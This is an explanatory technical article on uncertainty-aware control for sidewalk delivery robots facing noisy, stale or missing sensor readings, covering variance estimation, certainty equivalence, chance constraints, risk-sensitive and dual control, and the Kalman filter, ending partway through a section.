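# Uncertainty-aware control under sensor noise and dropped observations: whether model variance should drive cautious action

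## Noisy and missing observations, predictive variance and cautious action

Uncertainty-aware control is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which an autonomous machine estimates how far off its predictions might be and uses that estimate in choosing what to do next. The usual proposal is that the machine should act cautiously when the estimate is high, giving up speed or progress to lower the chance of harm. For example, it could slow down, keep more distance or ask a person for help. Bad sensor data is the obvious case in which to try this, since a robot has little information besides what its sensors provide.

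Sidewalk delivery robots are a convenient example. About 100 of them run in Chicago, according to *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, a page from the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. They sometimes hit people. 404 Media obtained a police report about a robot at Arizona State University that changed direction abruptly, knocked over a university employee, and then reversed toward her while she was on the ground. The magazine Policy Options cites crash tests indicating that a 60-kilogram robot moving at 11 km/h could severely injure people, especially children.

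Suppose a delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second toward a pedestrian 6 metres ahead. Its sensors report the distance to the pedestrian ten times a second, and each report is an observation. At first the reported distance shrinks by a steady 0.2 metres per report. Then rain sets in and the reported distances start to jump around because of sensor noise, which is random error added to an observation. A moment later the reports stop arriving. Observations that never reach the agent (here, the software that steers the robot) are called dropped observations. The pedestrian is now between two and three seconds away, and the software has to pick a speed.

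### Five ways a reading can go wrong

What the software can do about a bad reading depends a lot on what is wrong with it. Here are five consecutive distance readings, in metres, under five different faults.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Random noise | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Bias | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Flagged missing reading | 6.0 | 5.8 | none | none | none |
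| Stale reading that passes for fresh | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Masked channel | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random noise errs in both directions, so averaging several readings removes much of it, and software can detect the scatter. Bias shifts every reading the same way, so averaging does not remove it and the readings look as smooth as correct ones. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of faults in cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), gives the example of a slightly misaligned radar antenna, which shifts every bearing by the same angle. A bias can also grow slowly. *Tureis* (2026), a study of faults in smart-home sensors, calls this drift and lists it separately from unusually high noise.

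A missing reading does much less harm if it is marked as missing. *Belief Roadmaps with Uncertain Landmark Evanescence* (2025), on robots that navigate by landmarks, adds a symbol for "no measurement" to the set of possible measurements. The absence of a measurement then becomes evidence too. For example, if a detector that reliably detects people within 10 metres returns the symbol, the pedestrian may have walked behind a parked van.

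The stale reading is worse. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox, defines staleness as the time at which the latest data should have been captured minus the time at which the sensor captured it. Staleness arises easily because the parts of a robot run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford textbook, describes a drone whose object detector runs 30 times a second, its planner 10 times and its flight controller 200 times, each using the most recent output of the others. If a sensor hangs, the other parts keep using its last reading. If that reading freezes at 5.8 metres while the robot moves towards the pedestrian at 2 metres per second, the pedestrian is 3.8 metres away one second later. Worse, the constant distance makes the pedestrian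 appear to be backing away at the robot's speed. A timestamp on each reading would show that it was old, and Fan and colleagues recommend using readings up to some age, such as 150 milliseconds, and discarding older ones.

Discarding a sensor's data is often done by masking, which replaces the data with a fixed value, usually zero. During training, Fan and colleagues zero the processed signal of the camera, the radar or the lidar in 20% of cases, so that the network learns to manage with the other two. A network without such training processes the zero as an ordinary reading. It may then place the pedestrian right against the robot's front panel if the channel encodes distance, or miss the pedestrian if the channel encodes how strongly something looks like a person.

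A silent fault is a noisy, stale or missing observation that the agent treats as normal. Whether a fault is silent depends on the software as much as on the sensor, since the same dead radar can produce a row of "none" in one robot and a row of 5.8s in another. (Possenti and colleagues use "silent failure" more narrowly, for a crashed driver or interface that stops sending data.)

### The state estimate and its variance

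Software rarely steers on raw readings. It combines them with the robot's own motion into a state estimate, here a best guess of the pedestrian's position and speed, which it cannot observe exactly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the general form, in which the agent maintains a belief state $p(s_t \mid h_t)$. This assigns a probability to every state $s_t$ that the world might be in at time $t$, given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far. At each step, the software first moves the old probabilities forward using a model of how robots and pedestrians move, then reweights them by how well each candidate state fits the new observation. A point estimate, such as the mean, reduces these probabilities to one number. The variance measures how widely they spread around the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the same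 spread in metres.

When an observation drops out and the software registers the gap, the variance grows because the pedestrian might have moved and there is no new reading to narrow the possibilities. The Kalman filter is the standard way to do this calculation when errors are bell-shaped. With noisy readings, the effect on the variance is less certain because it depends on the sensor noise level the software is given. *Active Noise Floor Estimation for Reliability-Optimal POMDPs* (2026) separates uncertainty about the current state from uncertainty about the sensor's noise level. If rain triples the real scatter in the readings but the software keeps its dry-weather setting, the calculated uncertainty about the state can stay too small.

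A variance is also a crude summary. If the pedestrian was last seen heading for a parked van, the probability may be concentrated in two places, in front of the van and behind it. The mean then lies inside the van, where the pedestrian can't be. The variance is rightly large, but it doesn't show which side is free.

Control also needs a forecast, such as where the pedestrian will be in one second. The predictive variance is the spread of possible values for that forecast under the agent's model. It includes uncertainty about where the pedestrian is now and about what the pedestrian will do next.

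### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually split predictive variance into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) define both in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, and most later work repeats their definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the observations, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and enough data would remove it.

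To compute both, one needs several versions of the model. They can be an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately for the same task, or one network run many times with random units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Each version $t$ out of $T$ outputs a prediction $\mu_t$ and its own estimate of the noise variance, $\sigma_t^2$. The total is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar{\mu})^2,$$

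where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average prediction. The first term is aleatoric and the second, the disagreement between versions, is epistemic. Say that every version gives the pedestrian's future position a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and that the predictions themselves scatter with a standard deviation of 0.4. The total variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 square metres, or a standard deviation of half a metre.

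Whether sensor noise belongs in the first term depends on the training data. If the data included readings taken in rain, the network could learn that such readings go with large errors, and $\sigma_t$ rises when it rains. If all the data came from dry days, the network was never trained to raise $\sigma_t$ for this sort of input. Rain is then a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and if any number rises, it should be the disagreement. *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Data in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) treats motion-blurred hands as a case of aleatoric uncertainty and, because no training set included them, also as unfamiliar input.

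Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, argue that the two terms should move together, so that even a familiar kind of input produces high model uncertainty if heavy noise corrupts it. Their method propagates the sensor's known noise level through every layer of the network, so that it affects both terms. Without such a link, a controller that relies only on the disagreement can miss noise that was present in the training data, and one that relies only on the learned noise estimate can miss noise that wasn't.

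The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is also blurry. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model, by tracking more variables, can sometimes resolve what another model treats as irreducible noise. A network that also receives rain-gauge readings, for example, might explain some of the scatter that previously looked random. Conversely, Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some epistemic uncertainty survives any amount of ordinary training data. In Young's construction, a hidden coin flip determines the answer to one question, but all the training data comes from a region where the coin has no effect. A million more examples from that region leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, while a single example from outside removes it. For the robot, the coin could be whether its radar sees ghost echoes on wet pavement.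 No number of dry-weather trips would settle that, so the robot would need data from wet conditions.

### How variance can enter a decision

A controller can ignore uncertainty in its observations. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026) calls this the blind policy, in which the agent treats the most probable label as correct and acts on it.

One method is to penalise variance. The planner chooses the action with the lowest score, which is the expected cost plus a weight $\lambda$ times the predictive variance. Suppose that going straight past the pedestrian takes 10 seconds and the predicted gap between robot and pedestrian has a variance of 0.25 square metres, while a detour takes 12 seconds with a variance of 0.04. At $\lambda = 5$ the scores are 11.25 and 12.2, so the robot goes straight. At $\lambda = 20$ they are 15 and 12.8, so it takes the detour. The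 sensor data are the same in both cases, and the action changes only because the designer chose a different $\lambda$.

A safety margin can grow with the standard deviation of the model's prediction. Under the rule "stay 1 metre away, plus two standard deviations", a controller keeps 1.2 metres away when the standard deviation is 0.1 metres and 2 metres away when it is 0.5. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 metres but its errors are typically around 0.5, the margin is 80 centimetres too short.

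When the variance exceeds a threshold, the main controller can also hand over to a fallback policy, a simpler or more conservative controller. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives an ordered list of fallbacks for when no candidate action passes its safety check: stop, back up to the last state that had a safe option, search again among more candidates, call a human operator. The agent can also take another observation, which in *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* uses extra energy but gives a more reliable reading. Looking again makes sense after a brief loss of data packets, but it won't help if the sensor driver has crashed, because the data will not return until something restarts the driver.

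Instead of writing a rule, the designer can also give a trained policy the variance, or the age of the last reading, as another input. Training then determines how that input affects the action, if at all.

The last option is to ask a person for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the robot computes a set of plausible actions and asks for help when the set contains more than one. The method responds to ambiguity about what to do, which isn't the same as variance. The pedestrian's position may be uncertain by half a metre, but if every possible position calls for braking, the set contains only one action and the robot doesn't ask.

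### Three links

Variance protects the pedestrian only if degraded input raises the variance, the higher variance changes the action, and the new action is safer than the one it replaced. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A sensor can fail without its readings becoming more scattered. If it freezes and returns five identical readings, software that judges sensors by their recent scatter would rate it as excellent, even though the robot is no longer getting new measurements. A constant bias adds no scatter either, so the software would also miss it.

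Variance can rise without changing what the robot does. If the standard deviation climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 metres but the threshold for the fallback is 0.5, the robot drives on as before. A penalty can fail less obviously. If the rain adds 0.3 to the variance of both going straight and the detour, the variances become 0.55 and 0.34. They still differ by 0.21, so the rain doesn't change the ranking for any value of $\lambda$. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots that combine reasoning with physical action, say that estimating uncertainty becomes useful only when it changes the control strategy.

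A robot can also make things worse by changing its action when it is uncertain. It may stop, as designed, in the middle of a crosswalk while a car is turning toward it, or back away from one pedestrian into another. The outcome depends heavily on the fallback action. In the simulation in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), the same high uncertainty score triggers either of two alternative fallbacks, waiting or continuing straight ahead. Chen and colleagues add that uncertainty does not always justify stopping. They suggest that an uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, but that the same uncertainty should rule out an action it can't undo. They would also consider the drawbacks of taking another observation and whether it is likely to resolve the uncertainty.

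Claims that variance makes a robot safer also need a fair comparison. A robot can avoid hitting people by never moving, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate. A robot can also be fairly safe by always moving slowly, without using variance. The informative test compares the variance-driven robot with one that gives up the same amount of speed without using its variance. If the two hit people equally often, the lower speed explains the safety gain and the variance added nothing.

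## Control theory: when variance changes the best action

For one large class of control problems, the best possible controller ignores variance and acts as if the state estimate were exactly right. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established this result, called certainty equivalence, in the 1950s. It requires linear dynamics, a quadratic cost (one that grows with the square of the error) and noise that adds to the motion and the measurements. A robot among pedestrians breaks these conditions in several ways. Depending on which condition fails, the best response to higher variance can be a weaker action, a stronger one, or one chosen to gain information.

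### Steering by the estimate alone

Say that a delivery robot is trying to follow the centre line of a path. Its offset from the line is $x$ metres, and a steering command $u$ changes the offset at the next step:

$$x' = ax + bu + w.$$

Here $a$ describes how the offset develops by itself, $b$ is the control gain (how strongly the command acts), and $w$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $W$. The robot has only an estimate $\hat{x}$ of its offset, with variance $P$. Each step costs $x'^2 + ru^2$, where $r$ is the price of steering hard. Errors in the estimate and in the motion average to zero, so the expected cost is

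$$(a\hat{x}+bu)^2 + ru^2 + a^2P + W.$$

The last two terms don't contain $u$, so they can't affect which command is best. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -ab\hat{x}/(b^2+r)$. With $a=b=r=1$ and an estimated offset of 0.4 metres, the best command is −0.2, whether $P$ is 0.01 or 1. The larger variance raises the expected cost of every command by 0.99.

The lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Problems* prove that commands in a linear system don't affect how well the sensors can measure the state later. If they did, the variance would matter when planning over many steps. If two robots experience identical noise but only one steers, the software can subtract the known effect of its commands from the readings, and what remains is the same for both robots. Their estimation errors are therefore identical at every step. The proof doesn't need Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, which only makes the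 estimate easier to compute.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a programming lecture for economists, checks the result numerically. In a one-dimensional problem, it raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3. The best command stays at about −0.52 times the state, while the loss grows with the noise variance. Sensor noise still affects behaviour in such a system, because a good filter gives a noisy reading less weight and the estimate moves less. But once the software has the estimate, the variance does not change the best command.

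The rule "replace the unknowns by their averages" is ambiguous because the result depends on how the unknowns are expressed. If an unknown quantity is 1 or 9 with equal probability, its average is 5. But if the designer works with its square root, which is 1 or 3, the average is 2, and squaring that gives 4. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, removed this ambiguity by averaging actions instead. Their definition takes the best action for every way the unknowns could turn out, then the mean of those actions given the observations. They proved that the linear-quadratic problem with Gaussian noise has the certainty equivalence property in this stricter sense.

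The result relies on the symmetry of the squared cost. Ending up 30 centimetres left of the line is as bad as 30 centimetres right of it, so uncertainty is no reason to steer toward either side.

### Speed limits from a chance constraint

Distance to a pedestrian is different. Suppose the robot estimates that a pedestrian is $d = 10$ metres ahead. If the true distance is 11 metres, the robot loses a little time. If it is 9, the robot may hit someone. One way to express the asymmetry is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a bad event. Let the cap be 5% and let the distance error be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_d$. The true distance falls below $d - 1.645\sigma_d$ only 5% of the time, so the robot should be able to stop within that distance:

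$$\frac{v^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} \le d - 1.645\,\sigma_d.$$

*Moving Obstacle Collision Avoidance via Chance-Constrained MPC with CBF* (2023) uses the general lemma behind this step, which turns a Gaussian chance constraint into an ordinary inequality with a fixed number of standard deviations as the margin. A stricter cap of 0.1% would need 3.09 of them. For brakes that slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, the 5% rule gives these speeds:

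| Standard deviation of distance (m) | Distance the robot may count on (m) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The estimate is 10 metres in every row, so only the variance lowers the speed. Raising the standard deviation from 0 to 1 metre slows the robot by 0.5 m/s. The robot stops when the standard deviation reaches 6.1 metres, and the last metre of increase before that point slows it by 2.6 m/s.

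*Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for robots that plan paths around pedestrians. More uncertainty about the pedestrian makes the robot react earlier and keep more distance, which lengthens its path and increases control effort.

Speed can also increase the variance. *Quadcopter Trajectory Time Minimization and Robust Collision Avoidance via Optimal Time Allocation* (2023) models a drone whose position uncertainty grows in proportion to its speed, and derives a speed limit from the permitted collision probability. If the delivery robot's $\sigma_d$ were 0.5 metres for every m/s of speed, the rule above would give a speed of 4.9 m/s. Slowing down would then both shorten the robot's stopping distance and improve its estimate.

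The factor 1.645 depends on the Gaussian assumption, and real distance errors can have much fatter tails. If the designer knows only the mean and variance, covering the worst possible distribution requires a factor of 4.36 for the same 5%. The permitted speed then drops from 5.8 to about 4.8 m/s at $\sigma_d = 1$, and at $\sigma_d = 4$ the robot is not allowed to move. *U-OBCA* (2026), a collision-avoidance method for unknown noise distributions, covers a smaller set of distributions. It enforces the cap for every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of an estimated one. This distance measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

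A chance constraint limits the probability of bad events but ignores their severity. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) illustrates this with two controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. A rule that judges each controller by the smallest cost it exceeds at most 30% of the time selects the second, because 1.99 is less than 2. Similarly, the delivery robot's 5% cap counts a nudge at walking pace the same as a collision at full speed.

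### When the effect of the action is uncertain

Certainty equivalence also fails if the robot is unsure what its own commands do. On wet ground the wheels slip, so a command to move back one metre might move the robot half a metre or two. Suppose that the robot knows its offset $x$ exactly, but that its gain $b$ is uncertain, with mean $\hat{b}$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. Leaving out the price of steering, the expected squared offset at the next step is

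$$(ax+\hat{b}u)^2 + \sigma_b^2u^2 + W.$$

The variance now multiplies $u^2$, so a larger command makes the outcome more uncertain. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{a\hat{b}x}{\hat{b}^2+\sigma_b^2}.$$

The table assumes $a = 1$, $\hat{b} = 1$ and an offset of one metre. It leaves out the additive noise $W$, which is the same for every command.

| $\sigma_b$ | Best command | Expected squared error with it | Expected squared error if the robot ignores $\sigma_b$ |
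|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 9.00 |

Doing nothing would leave an error of 1, so a controller that ignores its uncertainty about the gain does worse than one that never acts once $\sigma_b$ exceeds 1.

Control theorists call this formula cautious control, but "cautious" here means only a smaller command. Let $x$ be the robot's speed above some target and $u$ its braking command. If rain makes the effect of the brakes uncertain, the formula gives lighter braking, because the squared penalty is as large for ending up too slow as for ending up too fast. Lighter braking is wrong near a pedestrian, where a chance constraint on stopping distance would make the robot respond to the same uncertainty by braking earlier.

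In some systems even the best command isn't enough. Substituting it into the expected error shows that each step multiplies the squared offset, on average, by

$$m = \frac{a^2\sigma_b^2}{\hat{b}^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

before new noise arrives. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that beyond a computable level of parameter uncertainty, the problem of controlling such a system indefinitely has no solution. With a known $a$, the threshold is $m = 1$. If errors grow by 20% per step without control ($a = 1.2$) and $\hat{b} = 1$, the limit is a $\sigma_b$ of about 1.5. At $\sigma_b = 2$, $m$ is 1.15, and the expected squared error roughly quadruples in ten steps whatever the controller does.

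The threshold exists only if $|a| > 1$, meaning that uncorrected errors grow. This is true of a robot balancing on two wheels. A four-wheeled robot, unlike the balancing robot, can stand still and wait without falling over.

Discounting future costs can hide the problem. In *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977) multiplied the cost of each later step by a discount factor $\alpha$ below 1, and found that an optimal rule then exists up to $m = 1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ the limit is 1.25, so the example with $m = 1.15$ has an optimal rule again, but its errors still grow without bound. Ku, Athans and Varaiya therefore recommend checking separately that the system is stable.

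### Penalising risk itself

The costs so far were averages, with or without a safety limit. A designer can also make the controller averse to risk as such. In risk-sensitive control, the controller minimises

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C}\right],$$

where $C$ is the total cost and a positive $\theta$ sets the degree of risk aversion. The exponential gives very bad outcomes extra weight. For small $\theta$ the expression is close to $\mathbb{E}[C] + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$, the mean plus a penalty on variance. David Jacobson solved the linear-quadratic version in 1973 for a state that the controller observes exactly. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, extended the solution to noisy measurements and showed that modified forms of certainty equivalence survive.

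Noise now changes the action, though not in the direction one might expect. *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a chapter of course notes, works through a one-step example. An object is at distance $x$ from its target, a control $u$ moves it to $x - u$, and noise with variance $\Sigma$ then displaces it further. The cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}[Ru^2 + S(x-u+w)^2]$, and the best control is

$$u = \frac{Sx}{S+R-\theta\Sigma SR}.$$

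With $S=R=x=1$, $u$ is 0.5 without risk aversion and rises to 0.67 when $\theta\Sigma = 0.5$. The effort penalty $Ru^2$ is known in advance, while noise does more harm when the object is far from its target. A risk-averse controller therefore makes a larger correction, whereas it would make a smaller one if the gain were uncertain.

The criterion works only up to a certain level of risk aversion. If $\theta\Sigma S$ reaches 1 in this example, the expected exponential cost is infinite for every action, so the criterion can't rank them. The notes use the term "neurotic breakdown" for the extreme in which pessimism overrides the known statistics.

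The simpler penalty, mean plus variance, has a worse flaw, because it can lead a robot to choose a controller that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. With a weight of 1 on the variance, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. The robot picks the second because its higher cost in the first situation lowers the variance by more than it raises the mean. Majumdar and Pavone recommend measures such as conditional value at risk, the average cost over some worst fraction of outcomes, which never give a lower score to a controller that is worse in this way.

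### Acting to learn

If the gain $b$ is fixed but unknown, the robot can learn it by acting, because each command both moves the system and produces information about it. Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control around 1960 for controllers that take this into account. Learning can't help in the threshold examples of Athans and colleagues, where a new gain is drawn at random at every step.

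The cautious formula does not account for what the robot could learn from its actions, so the robot can keep acting weakly and remain uncertain. Suppose $\sigma_b = 3$, the offset is one metre and the noise variance is 1. The formula gives a command of −0.1, whose effect the robot can hardly distinguish from noise. Observing the result reduces the robot's variance for the gain only from 9 to 8.3, whereas a command of −1 would have reduced it to 0.9. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case, the "turn-off phenomenon", in which high uncertainty suppresses action and therefore persists. In their simulation of a two-step problem, the average cost has its minima on either side of zero, so some push in either direction is better than none.

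Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much probing is worth. They simulated a system that drifts 3.5 units away from its target per step. The controller has two steps to counteract the drift, and its variance for the gain is 0.5 in both cases below. Costs are averages over 10,000 runs.

| Controller | Expected gain −0.5 | Expected gain 0 |
|---|---|---|
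| Ignores uncertainty | 17.18 | 24.10 |
| Cautious | 12.53 | 24.10 |
| Approximate dual control | 12.65 | 18.70 |
| Best first command, found by search | 12.50 | 17.60 |

With an expected gain of −0.5, caution is nearly optimal, and ignoring the uncertainty raises the cost by more than a third. With an expected gain of zero, a positive command is as likely to push the system up as down, so the first two controllers begin by doing nothing. The dual controller starts with a command of 2.4, observes which way the system moves and uses that in the second step. In the other five cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, caution mattered more than probing. This may be partly because the two-step horizon leaves the controller little time to use what it learns.

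The same variance can thus make a controller's commands smaller or larger. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2025) presents a family of controllers that differ only in a weight $\rho$. For the robot on wet ground, the formula is $u = -a\hat{b}x/(\hat{b}^2-\rho\sigma_b^2)$. With $a$, $\hat{b}$, $x$ and $\sigma_b$ all equal to 1, $\rho = -1$ gives a cautious command of −0.5, while $\rho = 0$ ignores the variance and gives −1. Setting $\rho = 0.5$ gives −2, a deliberately large command from which the robot learns more.

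*Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration* (Wang, Colin and colleagues, 2025) still describes exact dual control as computationally intractable for most problems, because the controller has to plan over every belief state it might reach. Designers instead use approximations like Ritschel's or add small test signals to a cautious controller.

Probing also matters for uncertainty about the state. In the linear problem at the start of this section, commands didn't affect how well the robot could measure its offset, but a real robot sees more if it edges sideways to look past a parked van. Bar-Shalom and Tse claimed in 1974 that certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions don't affect later uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one half of the proof. In their counterexample, a sensor reports only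 whether the state is positive or negative, and only at every second step. The command affects later uncertainty, but the certainty-equivalent command of zero also minimises that uncertainty. So in this class of problems, certainty equivalence holds whenever actions don't affect later uncertainty, but it can also hold when they do.

### The variance of a collision probability

Some robots navigate by using an ensemble of learned models to predict each action's collision probability, and add a penalty when the models disagree. Suppose a robot with two equally weighted models can take a street or an alley. Both models predict a collision probability of 0.1 for the street, while for the alley one predicts 0 and the other 0.2. The mean is 0.1 for both routes, but the variance is 0 for the street and 0.01 for the alley. If the robot adds 5 times the variance to the mean, the street scores 0.10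 and the alley 0.15, so the robot takes the street.

For a single trip, this preference has no basis in expected cost, because the robot will collide with probability 0.1 on either route. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argued that a decision-maker who will get no further information must use the mean of the possible probabilities. The total variance of the outcome is also the same on the street and in the alley, at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The penalty applies only to the part of that variance that comes from disagreement.

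The two routes carry different risks over repeated trips. If the alley's true risk is either 0 or 0.2 and stays the same from trip to trip, the chance of ten trips without a collision is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^{10}) = 0.55$ in the alley and $0.9^{10} = 0.35$ on the street. The penalty picks the street, where the robot is more likely to hit someone over those ten trips.

| | Street (0.1 and 0.1) | Alley (0 and 0.2) |
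|---|---|---|
| Collision on one trip | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No collision in ten trips | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Two or more collisions in ten trips | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The alley would lose its advantage if its risk were drawn afresh for every trip, because the chance of ten safe trips would then be 0.35 there too. In *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials*, Myers (1993) simulated this difference with a rule whose success rate is either 25% or 75%, with equal probability. If the rate changes at random between trials, total scores over 100 trials are distributed like those of a rule with a known rate of 50%. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the scores form two clusters, one high and one low. The average score is the same in both cases, so Myers concludes that the spread matters only for repeated trials whose value isn't proportional to the score, for example because some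 outcomes are catastrophic.

Uncertainty about a pedestrian's position needs separate treatment because it helps determine the collision probability. Suppose the robot sweeps a strip one metre wide and estimates that a pedestrian is standing two metres to the side of the strip's centre. If the standard deviation of the position estimate rises from 0.2 to 1 metre, the probability that the pedestrian is in the strip rises from almost nothing to 6%. If the estimate instead puts the pedestrian in the middle of the strip, the same increase lowers the probability from 99% to 38%. A planner that calculates the collision probability correctly already includes this effect, so an extra penalty on position variance would count it twice.

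### Reasons to penalise disagreement anyway

The expected number of collisions is the same on both routes, but they cluster more in the alley. The chance of two or more collisions in ten trips is 31% there and 26% on the other route. This matters if harm grows faster than the number of collisions. For example, a city might forgive one accident but ban the robots after the second. A fleet makes the problem worse because a thousand robots with the same software would all be wrong about the alley.

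Another reason is that disagreement can show where a closer look would help. Suppose the loss is 100 for a collision, 5 for a detour, and 1 for a closer look that reveals which model is right. On the street, the models agree, so looking can't change the robot's choice, and it takes the detour for a loss of 5. In the alley, the robot should look first. Half the time it finds no risk and goes ahead, and half the time it takes the detour, for an average loss of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. High disagreement is a good reason to pause in the alley, but a plain variance penalty would steer the robot away from it, even though the alley has the lower average loss when the robot can look first.

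A designer may also refuse to give the two models equal weight. Majumdar and Pavone point out that people tend to dislike gambles whose odds they don't know, and that "distributional robustness" expresses this dislike mathematically. The designer takes a set of probabilities that might be right and plans for the worst of them, which for the alley is 0.2. The designer has to judge how large the set should be, since a set that included every conceivable danger would keep the robot in the depot.

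The best argument for the penalty is that the mean itself may be wrong. All the calculations above treat 0.1 as a fair average, which is reasonable for input like the training data. But networks that have never processed images from a rain-covered lens may output low collision probabilities for no good reason, and averaging them doesn't correct the error. Suppose collisions occurred on past trips in 10% of cases where the models agreed on 0.1, but in 25% of cases where they averaged 0.1 and disagreed as much as they do about the alley. The right figure for the alley is then 0.25, and a penalty weight of 15 on the variance would produce it ($0.1 + 15 \times 0.01$).

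On this argument, the penalty corrects a biased prediction, so the designer can measure the right weight instead of choosing it by taste. If the records showed fewer collisions than predicted when the models disagreed strongly, the weight should be negative. If all the models make the same mistake about the rain-covered lens, their predictions will agree and the penalty will not correct the mistake.

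## Estimation theory: how variance responds to noise and missing measurements

The variance was given in the examples so far, but a robot has to compute it, usually with the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960.

### Predict, compare, correct

Ten times a second, a stationary delivery robot measures the distance $x$ to a pedestrian who is shuffling about at a crossing. Distances here are in decimetres (10 centimetres), which keeps the numbers round. Between readings the distance changes to $ax + w$, where $w$ is random movement with variance $q$. Each reading is $y = x + v$, where $v$ is sensor noise with variance $r$. The filter stores an estimate $\hat{x}$ and its variance $P$, and repeats three steps:

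1. **Predict.** The estimate becomes $\hat{x}^- = a\hat{x}$ and the variance grows to $P^- = a^2P + q$.
2. **Compare.** The prediction error is $\nu = y - \hat{x}^-$. Its expected variance is $S = P^- + r$.
3. **Correct.** The estimate moves by a fraction $K = P^-/S$ of the prediction error, and the variance falls to $P = (1-K)P^-$.

Let $a = q = r = 1$, and start with an estimate of 50 and a variance of 1. The prediction is 50 with a variance of 2, so $K$ is 2/3. If the sensor reads 53, the new estimate is 52 with a variance of 0.667. The variance falls to 0.625 and 0.619 after the next two readings and settles at 0.618, a standard deviation of about 8 centimetres. From then on, each correction removes the 1 that the prediction added to the variance.

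When the software detects that a reading is missing, the filter skips the second and third steps, so the variance grows by 1 per missing reading, to 1.618, 2.618 and so on. After one second without readings, the variance is 10.6, and a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations has grown from 13 to 54 centimetres. The next good reading cuts the variance to 0.92.

### How many readings can go missing

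The pedestrian's variance grows steadily during a gap, but an unstable system's variance grows exponentially. If $x$ is the tilt of a two-wheeled robot and errors grow by 25% per step, then $a = 1.25$, and each missing reading multiplies the variance by $a^2 \approx 1.56$ and adds $q$.

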